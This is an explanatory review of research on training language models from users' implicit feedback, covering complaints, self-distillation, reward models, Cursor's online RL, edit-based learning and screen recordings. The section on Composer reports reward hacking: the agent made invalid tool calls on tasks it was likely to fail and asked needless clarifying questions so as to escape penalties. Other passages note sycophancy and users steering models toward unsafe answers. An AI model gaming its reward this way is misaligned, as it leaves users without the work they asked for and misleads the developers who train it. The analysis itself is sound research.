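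It's also unclear how much the users' complaints contributed. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores the answers and no user complains. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points on WildBench, more than the 3.3 it gained with real complaints. Preferring a model's new answers to older, weaker ones may account for part of the improvement.

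Jin and colleagues also rewrite criticised answers, but add a profile of the user. A language model summarises each person's past conversations, noting for example that they like short answers with statistics. The model then revises the criticised answer using the user's reply, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision for a user with that profile. Many answers get no reply from the user, so a second method generates 64 answers to a request, scores them with a reward model that takes the profile as input, and pairs the best with the worst. No user has reacted to any of these 64 answers, so the judgement comes from the reward model and the profile.

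To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers in this study kept real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones generated by Llama-3.1-8B. A complaint in the training data may therefore refer to a flaw that only the original answer had.

A judge model compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, taking each user's history into account. Training on rewrites raised the win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, and training on profile-based scores raised it to 51.3%. Ten human participants also preferred both trained models to the original Llama model, in 73% and 74% of comparisons. But the rewriting method depended heavily on a filter that used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites. Without the filter, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Such reward models usually learn from curated labels, so the method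 reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing the model with itself

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often improve an answer after reading the user's complaint. The method trains the model to make those improvements from the start, without classifying the reply or rewriting the answer.

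A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At position $i$ of the original answer, let $p_i$ be the probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens when it has read only the conversation and the answer up to that point. Let $q_i$ be the probabilities the same model gives when it has also read the user's follow-up. For the token $y_i$ that the answer actually contains, the method computes

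$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i(y_i)}{p_i(y_i)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i \,\big\|\, \bar{q}_i\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The bar marks the distribution that training holds fixed during an update, so the model's distribution without the follow-up moves towards its distribution with the follow-up. This is called self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

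In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose reading the complaint lowers the model's probability of putting a comma after "YES" from 0.8 to 0.1. Then $A_i = \log(0.1/0.8) = -2.1$ for the comma, and training discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its $A_i$ is $+0.4$, and training reinforces it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

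If the user instead asks "What is 27*4?" after receiving a draft email, the question contains no information about how to write the email. The model gives each token of the email almost the same probability with or without the question, so the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the update almost disappears. The researchers observed this in example conversations, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, and in some cases the model treated a change of subject as mild approval.

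The prompt also tells the model to use the user's follow-up message as guidance for its answer. This instruction matters because a complaint about length is most likely to come after a long answer, so a model that merely guessed what preceded the complaint would make long answers more probable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations from the WildFeedback collection, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after this training and after training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

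| Test | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but selecting conversations with clear feedback increased them. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point in mathematics and coding. The method is designed for answers written by the model being trained (on-policy data), but the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the objective is an approximation. Imitating those answers directly was still far worse, cutting the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

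Another 6,000 or so WildFeedback conversations ended after a single answer, so the method could not use them. Some of these users presumably had what they needed and others gave up, but any method that relies on the next message learns nothing from either group.

### Does it help to use what the user wrote?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that the user complained. They collected conversations with negative feedback from both logs and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. In one condition they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also gave it the old answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each condition.

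They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer requests in WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

| Log and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
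| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted data may help only with easier tasks. Another possibility they raise is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow instructions less closely when the request already spells out what the user wants, as WildBench requests do.

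A separate comparison on LMSYS supports the second explanation. A reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a chart and later says "label the y-axis in euros". The revised answer satisfies both messages, but a model trained to produce it from the first message alone learns to use euros without being asked.

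The complaints didn't reliably identify the most useful conversations either. With the complaint hidden, models trained on randomly chosen conversations scored slightly higher than those trained on criticised ones in all four WildBench comparisons and in two of the four on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues also trained with KTO, which encourages answers that drew positive reactions and discourages those that drew negative ones, without needing paired answers. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

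Other experiments also suggest that the content of a reply matters less than expected. DRIFT did nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. Jin and colleagues found that rewriting with the user's reply, instead of from scratch, raised the win rate on their user-based test from 46.3% to 52.0%. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 34.7% to 35.2%. Replies seem most useful for learning what particular people want, which a benchmark of isolated questions barely measures.

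Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate feedback that applies generally from feedback that applies only in some cases. They split each user reply into parts and check each part against the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, a "Spec" if only some valid answers do, and a "Null" if it gives no reliable direction. If the original request set a length limit, a reminder of that limit is a Fix. Asking for an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and asking for an unrelated poem is a Null.

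Fixes change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation, with a penalty that keeps it close to its previous behaviour. A separate small set of weights is trained on the Specs to predict, from each new request and draft answer, whether a refinement is needed. In the chart example, euros would be a Spec, so the model wouldn't add them by default. Li and colleagues report strong results on real WildChat feedback and on MemoryBench, where the feedback is simulated. The same language model labels which parts are Fixes and which are Specs, so its labelling errors affect what the system learns.

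### Reward models and unsafe requests

The methods above train the assistant directly or use an existing reward model. Peng and colleagues instead train a reward model on real users' reactions, which can then score answers to new requests. They classify WildChat follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discard the ambiguous middle level. This leaves about 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4. For each answer, the model predicts the probability that its label $\ell$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and adds them up:

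$$R = 1 + P(\ell > 1) + P(\ell > 2) + P(\ell > 3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this approach doesn't need two answers to the same request.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to merely well-presented ones. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Training on data from ten times as many users gave better results when the total amount of data stayed the same. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model raised Llama's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model was used. That gain required fresh answers throughout training, as pairs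 collected in advance raised the average only to 58.6.

When an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user may complain, and the complaint then counts against the refusal. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained a smaller reward model without these corrections, its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had learned to favour answering almost everything.

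Praise causes the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, many praised answers came from conversations in which users tried to get around a model's safety training and encouraged the model to go further.

Self-distillation is also vulnerable to bad feedback. If a user insists on a false refund rule and the model gives in after reading the message, the update makes the model more likely to repeat the false rule next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in this way, and that their method can't tell a harmful signal from a harmless one. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxicity or in successful attacks on DRIFT's safety training. A model that learns to please users can also start agreeing with their mistakes, which is known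 as sycophancy.

### Adapting to one user

Some disagreement between users is a matter of taste, which a single model for everyone can't satisfy. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, adapt a model to each user without retraining it. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. UPSHIFT records them for the first answer in a conversation ($h_{s,0}$) and for a later answer that follows the user's feedback ($h_{s,1}$), and averages the difference over the user's $S$ conversations:

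$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}\big)$$

If a user keeps asking for shorter answers, averaging should largely cancel out the changes of topic but preserve the shift towards brevity. For a new request, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of $v_u$ to the hidden states.

All 40 users in the main test were simulated. A language model played each one from a public LinkedIn profile and held 60 conversations on random topics, and another model read the same profile and judged answers on new topics. The best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. But when five users were tested with other people's vectors, each user's own vector scored only about 32 to 72 points higher, so much of the improvement seems to come from changes that most of the simulated users liked.

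Models trained with self-distillation also adapted quickly to simulated users. When the user preferred short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted again. Simulated users usually have clear preferences and keep responding, so real people may be harder to learn from.

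### Learning from reactions every day

Most of these experiments train a model once or for a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* followed small models through 127 runs of up to a year, all with simulated users. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, the score of a model that learned from the true outcomes rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

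A judge that read only the user's request and reaction did less well. One version wrongly counted polite farewells such as "thank you so much for trying" as successes. In three of its five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 points on the first day, after the model had learned from one to three such messages, and never recovered. The models in these runs had mostly stopped buying anything.

A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. This cut the share of farewells and polite complaints it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of what they learned from was correct. These models learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with more than 20 when success was judged by the true outcome. That may have contributed to the decline,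 but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

Reading reactions correctly doesn't help if the user doesn't know what happened. In a second test, the model worked in customer service, where customers could see the conversation but not the database. They sincerely thanked it after it had failed to cancel a flight or used the wrong payment method. As a result, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When the model learned only from true successes, the rate still fell to 13%, so misplaced thanks explain only part of the decline.

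*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by using a simulated user's next message to judge the steps just before it, while keeping task completion as the main objective. This raised average scores across nine kinds of task compared with using the final outcome alone. The gains came mostly in telecom support, where users gave plenty of feedback, and performance fell in some other areas.

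## What do edits, acceptances and recordings of computer work show?

Programmers who use an AI-assisted editor give feedback every few seconds without typing a reply. The editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to insert them or keeps typing. Cursor, an editor now called Grok Build, trained its suggestion model, also called Tab, on these responses. The model makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

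Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so a coding assistant has to learn when to show nothing. One option is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the suggestion model itself, through the reward used in training.

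In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model does best by making suggestions only when their chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$ would move the threshold to $t$, so the developer decides how much a useless interruption matters by choosing $t$. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

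Training follows the policy gradient, a formula for the change in the model's weights $\theta$ that raises the average reward $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model did, and $R$ is the reward. The update makes suggestions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative reward less likely. The average is taken over suggestions from the current model, so the formula needs on-policy data. After every update, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond, which takes one and a half to two hours.

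The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. These figures don't measure whether users got more work done.

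### What counts as a rejection

Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, but they usually reject one by doing something else, so the editor's developer needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method. In this reproduction, the editor reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab press or the user makes another edit.

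This rule counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer studies it for twelve seconds before accepting it, types the suggested line by hand, or looks away to answer a question. A limit of thirty seconds would turn some of these rejections into acceptances without any change in behaviour. Long suggestions take longer to read, so a short limit may also teach the model to keep its suggestions short.

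RLinf did not have enough users to test the rule, so it trained a small model on 3,000 code samples and had a language model score each completion from 0 to 10 instead. The average score on 1,000 other samples rose from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters scored 6.5. The experiment shows that this kind of training can raise the scores a language model gives, but it provides no evidence about ten-second rejections.

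Acceptances are ambiguous too. A programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion before running the code, and may do so only to read it in place and then delete it. The tool's developer can check later whether the code is still there, which is one of the measures Cursor used for its larger model.

### Training a coding agent on its users

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the agent. In 2026 they described a training loop that uses real people:

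1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights according to those rewards.
3. The new version runs through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become worse at something.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the loop begins again.

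One round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. The rewards are still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that progress requires large batches. They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

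All three changes are in the right direction, but the announcement gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also reactions of the kind that the loop rewards, so they show that the model became better at earning those reactions. That is weaker evidence than an independent test of the code. The drop in waiting time may itself have put some users in a better mood.

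### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. The first gap involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

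Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores -1, and the model has a 30% chance of success on some task. A proper attempt scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so training makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls never enter the training data, so they receive no penalty, and they become a larger share of the model's behaviour as proper attempts become less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

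The second gap was that a clarifying question could not earn a penalty. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a risky edit could earn one, but a question contained no code to judge. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Questions can be useful, for example when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made an unnecessary question worse than an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

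Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and receives a question has to stop and answer it, and the bug is still there. How much inaction harms the user depends on what they asked for, and a reward based only on the agent's edits doesn't account for that harm.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating by a model is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to finish their work complain, which alerts developers to the exploit. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as broken tool calls or pointless questions. But users are less likely to notice a security hole in a login page, because the page works as well as a secure one when they accept it.

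### Feedback that arrives late

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. They expect this to make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

Late feedback makes it harder to tell which step caused the result. Suppose an agent chooses an unsuitable database in the first ten minutes of a six-hour task and does everything else well, but the user rejects the work. A single low reward for the whole task penalises the good steps as much as the bad one. Cursor's announcement of a later model, *Composer 2.5*, says that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and that assigning credit within them is becoming harder. The company responded by adding written feedback on particular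 parts of an attempt.

Long tasks also conflict with the five-hour loop. By the time the user rejects six hours of work, Cursor may have released another version, so the feedback concerns a model that is no longer in use. The developer can release less often, or train on off-policy data and accept the resulting errors.

### Code that stays in place

Programmers save finished changes to a project's history as commits, so researchers can measure how much of an agent's code is committed. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% was committed. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent or the user overwrote most of the rest.

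The survival rate was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, and 55.9% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say that the agent's output may have been better in the vibe-coding sessions, or that users may have checked it less. Their security scan suggests that better output isn't the whole explanation. Per committed line, vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities as code that people wrote themselves and about 3.2 times as many as code written jointly, so rewarding survival would favour the style of coding with the most security problems.

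The users were early adopters who agreed to share their logs, and about 69% of the data came from one agent, Claude Code. These users may well be more careful than average, since they corrected, rejected or interrupted an agent's work, or reported a failure, in half of all turns.

Survival after a commit is even harder to interpret. Code can stay unchanged for a year because it works, because nobody has opened the file, or because the team has abandoned the prototype. Earlier studies also disagreed about whether code from AI agents lasts as long as human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and repeated the analysis in 88 ways, changing, for example, how they tracked moved lines and whether they counted lines or whole contributions.

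Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, though by varying amounts. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses showed that programmers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines in the same project. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than after shuffling the labels at random.

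The reason for a change matters as well, because programmers rewrite good code when requirements change. Researchers often infer the reason from keywords such as "fix" in the commit message. Rahman and colleagues found that this method agreed poorly with 618 labels assigned by people (a kappa of 0.38), while labels from language models matched the human labels about as well as two people's labels match each other (0.69 to 0.72). Programmers seemed to change Devin's code and human-written code for different reasons only when the reasons were inferred from keywords. The labels "this code survived" and "this code needed fixing" therefore depend on the rule researchers choose, as does a rejection recorded after ten seconds.

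### Learning from edits

A user who rewrites part of a draft shows both what they disliked and what they wanted instead. The effort they spend also suggests that the change mattered to them. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) measured that effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Counted in words, changing "I would like a refund" to "I want a refund" has a distance of 2, because one word is replaced and another is deleted. The researchers counted tokens instead of words, and aimed to keep the total edit distance over many drafts as low as possible.

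Edit distance is a rough measure of effort. Moving a paragraph takes a few seconds but gives a large distance, because every word counts as deleted from one place and inserted in another. Adding the word "not" gives a distance of one word, though the user may have spent ten minutes working out that the sentence was wrong.

In one example from Gao and colleagues, an assistant summarises an article about farming in a paragraph and the user turns it into three bullet points. Their method, CIPHER, asks a language model to describe the preference behind such an edit, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with the text that prompted the draft. For a new request, it finds the most similar earlier requests, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The model doesn't change, and users can read and correct the description.

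Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with a GPT-4 simulated user whose preferred style depended on the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. An assistant that assumed the user had one style for everything did worse on summaries than one that learned nothing, because the style that suited one kind of document led to more edits in another.

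People took part only in small checks. In one, three people edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the other assistant's unchanged. But the researchers had told them which style to want, so the check doesn't show whether people's edits reveal their own preferences.

### One edit, three signals

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three ways to use edits as training data. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original (using DPO), or to reduce the predicted edit distance.

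The second option needs a reason to treat an edit as a comparison, since the user never saw two finished drafts side by side. Misra and colleagues supply one with an assumption about users. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ for request $x$ changes it to $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model, which balances low editing costs against staying close to the starting model. They assume that

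$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

So if $y'$ is three times as likely as $y$ under the ideal model, users change $y$ to $y'$ three times as often as they change $y'$ to $y$. With $c$ for the expected editing cost and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the Bradley-Terry form follows:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\lambda}\right)$$

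One way to infer preferences from edits is to assume that people probably prefer the text that needs less further editing. This assumption fails when people edit for reasons unrelated to the draft's quality.

The best signal also depends on how thoroughly users edit. Misra and colleagues simulated "strong" users, who corrected everything they disliked, and "weak" users, who corrected only some of it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each group's edits and tested it with strong users. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

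| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved summaries when users had corrected everything, but it barely helped when they had corrected only part, because it also copies the faults that remain. DPO worked better with partial edits because it assumes only that the edited text is better than the original. But when it learned from strong users, it made summaries worse than no training did. DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though the researchers cut off long repetitions. The last method tries out the trained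 models on live requests and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best in any column of the results, but its worst result was closer to the best available than any other method's worst result.

Real users probably resemble the weak ones, since few people correct everything in an email before they send it. Both studies also leave out edits with outside causes. Suppose an assistant drafts a refund request for a 9:15 train, and the user changes the time to 9:45 after looking at the ticket. The draft could not have contained the right time, and the change is not evidence of a style preference. CIPHER might still record that this user likes precise times. A user might also add a paragraph they dislike because their employer's lawyers require it.

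Unedited drafts can mislead in the opposite direction. When a user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it inferred as if it were correct. If the user was in a hurry and sent the email without reading it, any wrong preference is stored too and affects later drafts.

### Recordings of computer work

Edits and acceptances are responses to an AI system's output, whereas recordings of people's screens, clicks and keystrokes can also show work done without AI. Developers use these recordings to train agents that operate a computer. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a recording tool and collected AgentNet, a set of 22,625 desktop tasks across more than 140 applications and 190 websites. They recruited people through crowdsourcing sites and annotation companies to demonstrate tasks on their own computers. Companies can also record their staff at work, as Meta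 has done.

One task can produce thousands of raw events, which the researchers reduce to about 19 steps on average by combining separate key presses into text and keeping only the start and end of each mouse movement. The software then pairs each action with a picture of the screen just before it. For a click, it uses a picture from before the mouse began to move, because a cursor already resting on the correct button would reveal where to click.

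*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) shows how much training data one recording contains. A task with $N$ steps gives $N$ examples of predicting the next action and $N-1$ pairs of successive screens. From each pair, a model can learn which action caused the change, or what the screen will look like after a given action.

A model that Wang and colleagues trained to copy the recorded actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. They then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a plausible line of thought for each step, including a plan and a comment on earlier mistakes. Adding this reasoning, improving the mix of training data and using a larger model raised the success rate to 45.0%. The written reasoning helped a great deal, but none of it came from the people in the recordings. The process also dropped steps that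 the language model labelled wrong or redundant, which might have included a second check of a total by someone who cared about accuracy.

Later datasets keep more detail. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded experts performing about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications. The recordings comprise 55 hours of continuous video, with every click and keystroke timed to the millisecond. Existing models failed about 60% of the time in their first tests on this material. Continuous video preserves pauses and cursor detours, which might show where a person hesitated. The experts designed the tasks based on what they would do in a real job, but performed them as demonstrations for a dataset.

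Most screen video has no log of clicks and keys. Developers can train a model on logged recordings to infer the actions from the picture, then use it to label the rest. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used 154 hours of logged recordings, with 771,945 events. More than half of these were ordinary clicks and only 57 were middle clicks, so the model had little chance to learn the rarer actions. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a much larger version, which used 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings to label 11 million hours of video.

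Agents trained on these inferred labels did better at mouse control than agents trained on the contractors' own recordings, but learned typing more slowly. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower learning to errors in the labels. A letter that appears on the screen usually means that someone pressed that key, but a copy command leaves no visible mark until the person pastes the text, so an inferred label can record an action that nobody performed.

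Recordings can also train a reward model. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines AgentNet's human recordings with recordings of AI agents to train a model that judges whether the result of a task matches the instruction. The model does not learn whether the person would have preferred another way of doing the task. People prefer different methods even for the same task. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) recorded blind and low-vision people who had used screen readers for 14 years on average. A sequence of mouse clicks that is a good demonstration for a sighted user would be of little help to them.

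Recordings of ordinary life come closer to showing what people choose for themselves. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours in all. A language model turned the screenshots into descriptions of 360,000 actions. The researchers then trained a model to look at 16 recent actions, retrieve relevant notes about the person's habits, and predict the next eight actions. Its reward depended on how closely another model judged the prediction to match what the person did next.

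A single prediction matched what the person did next reasonably well 17.1% of the time, and 26% of the time when the model was most confident. These figures are respectable given how many things a person could do next, but they measure how well the model predicts actions, not whether it helps. In one of the researchers' examples, someone snoozes an alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth. If the prediction is correct, it gets a high reward whether the person is free to sleep in or about to miss a train.

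## What does it mean when a user does nothing?

A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who doesn't may have liked it, disliked it or never read it. A developer who trains a reward model on records of copying therefore has examples of answers that people probably liked, but no confirmed examples of answers they disliked.

Search companies faced this problem earlier, because searchers often find what they want on the results page and click nothing, which researchers call good abandonment. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) sampled Google queries that were followed by no click or further query within 24 hours. They judged from each query's wording whether an ideal results page could have answered it. On phones, such a page could or might have answered 55% of abandoned queries in the United States, 50% in China and 32% in Japan.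 On computers, the figures were 32%, 23% and 19%. These are upper bounds, and the researchers did not ask searchers whether they had found what they wanted. Google's actual results contained a full or possible answer for about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of those from computers.

*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams et al., 2016) points out that good abandonment undermines most measures of search satisfaction, which rely on clicks and reading time. A chat answer usually has no page to open, so a satisfied user has even less reason to do anything.

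### Liking and acting

ImplicitRM, a method by Wang and colleagues for training reward models on copies and similar signals, starts by separating two causes of a copy. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Let $T$ be 1 if the user would act on an answer they liked, and 0 if they would do nothing either way. The log records only the product:

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

| Group | $Y^*$ | $T$ | $Y$ | Example |
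|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active (PA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | The user pastes a refund rule into an email |
| Positive-passive (PP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | The user reads the rule and remembers it |
| Negative-active (NA) | 0 | 1 | 0 | The user wanted a rule to paste, but this one is for another train company |
| Negative-passive (NP) | 0 | 0 | 0 | The user finds a chat dull and leaves |

Only positive-active cases leave a trace. If the user never read an answer, $T=0$ and $Y^*$ is what they would have thought of it.

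The propensity $e(x)$ is the probability that a user who likes answer $x$ acts on it. The probability of a copy is therefore

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x)$$

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational ones. Users like 60% of the factual answers and copy half of those. They like 80% of the conversational answers but copy only 5% of those.

| | Factual | Conversational |
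|---|---|---|
| Answers that users liked | 600 | 800 |
| Answers that users copied | 300 | 40 |
| Answers that users liked but didn't copy | 300 | 760 |
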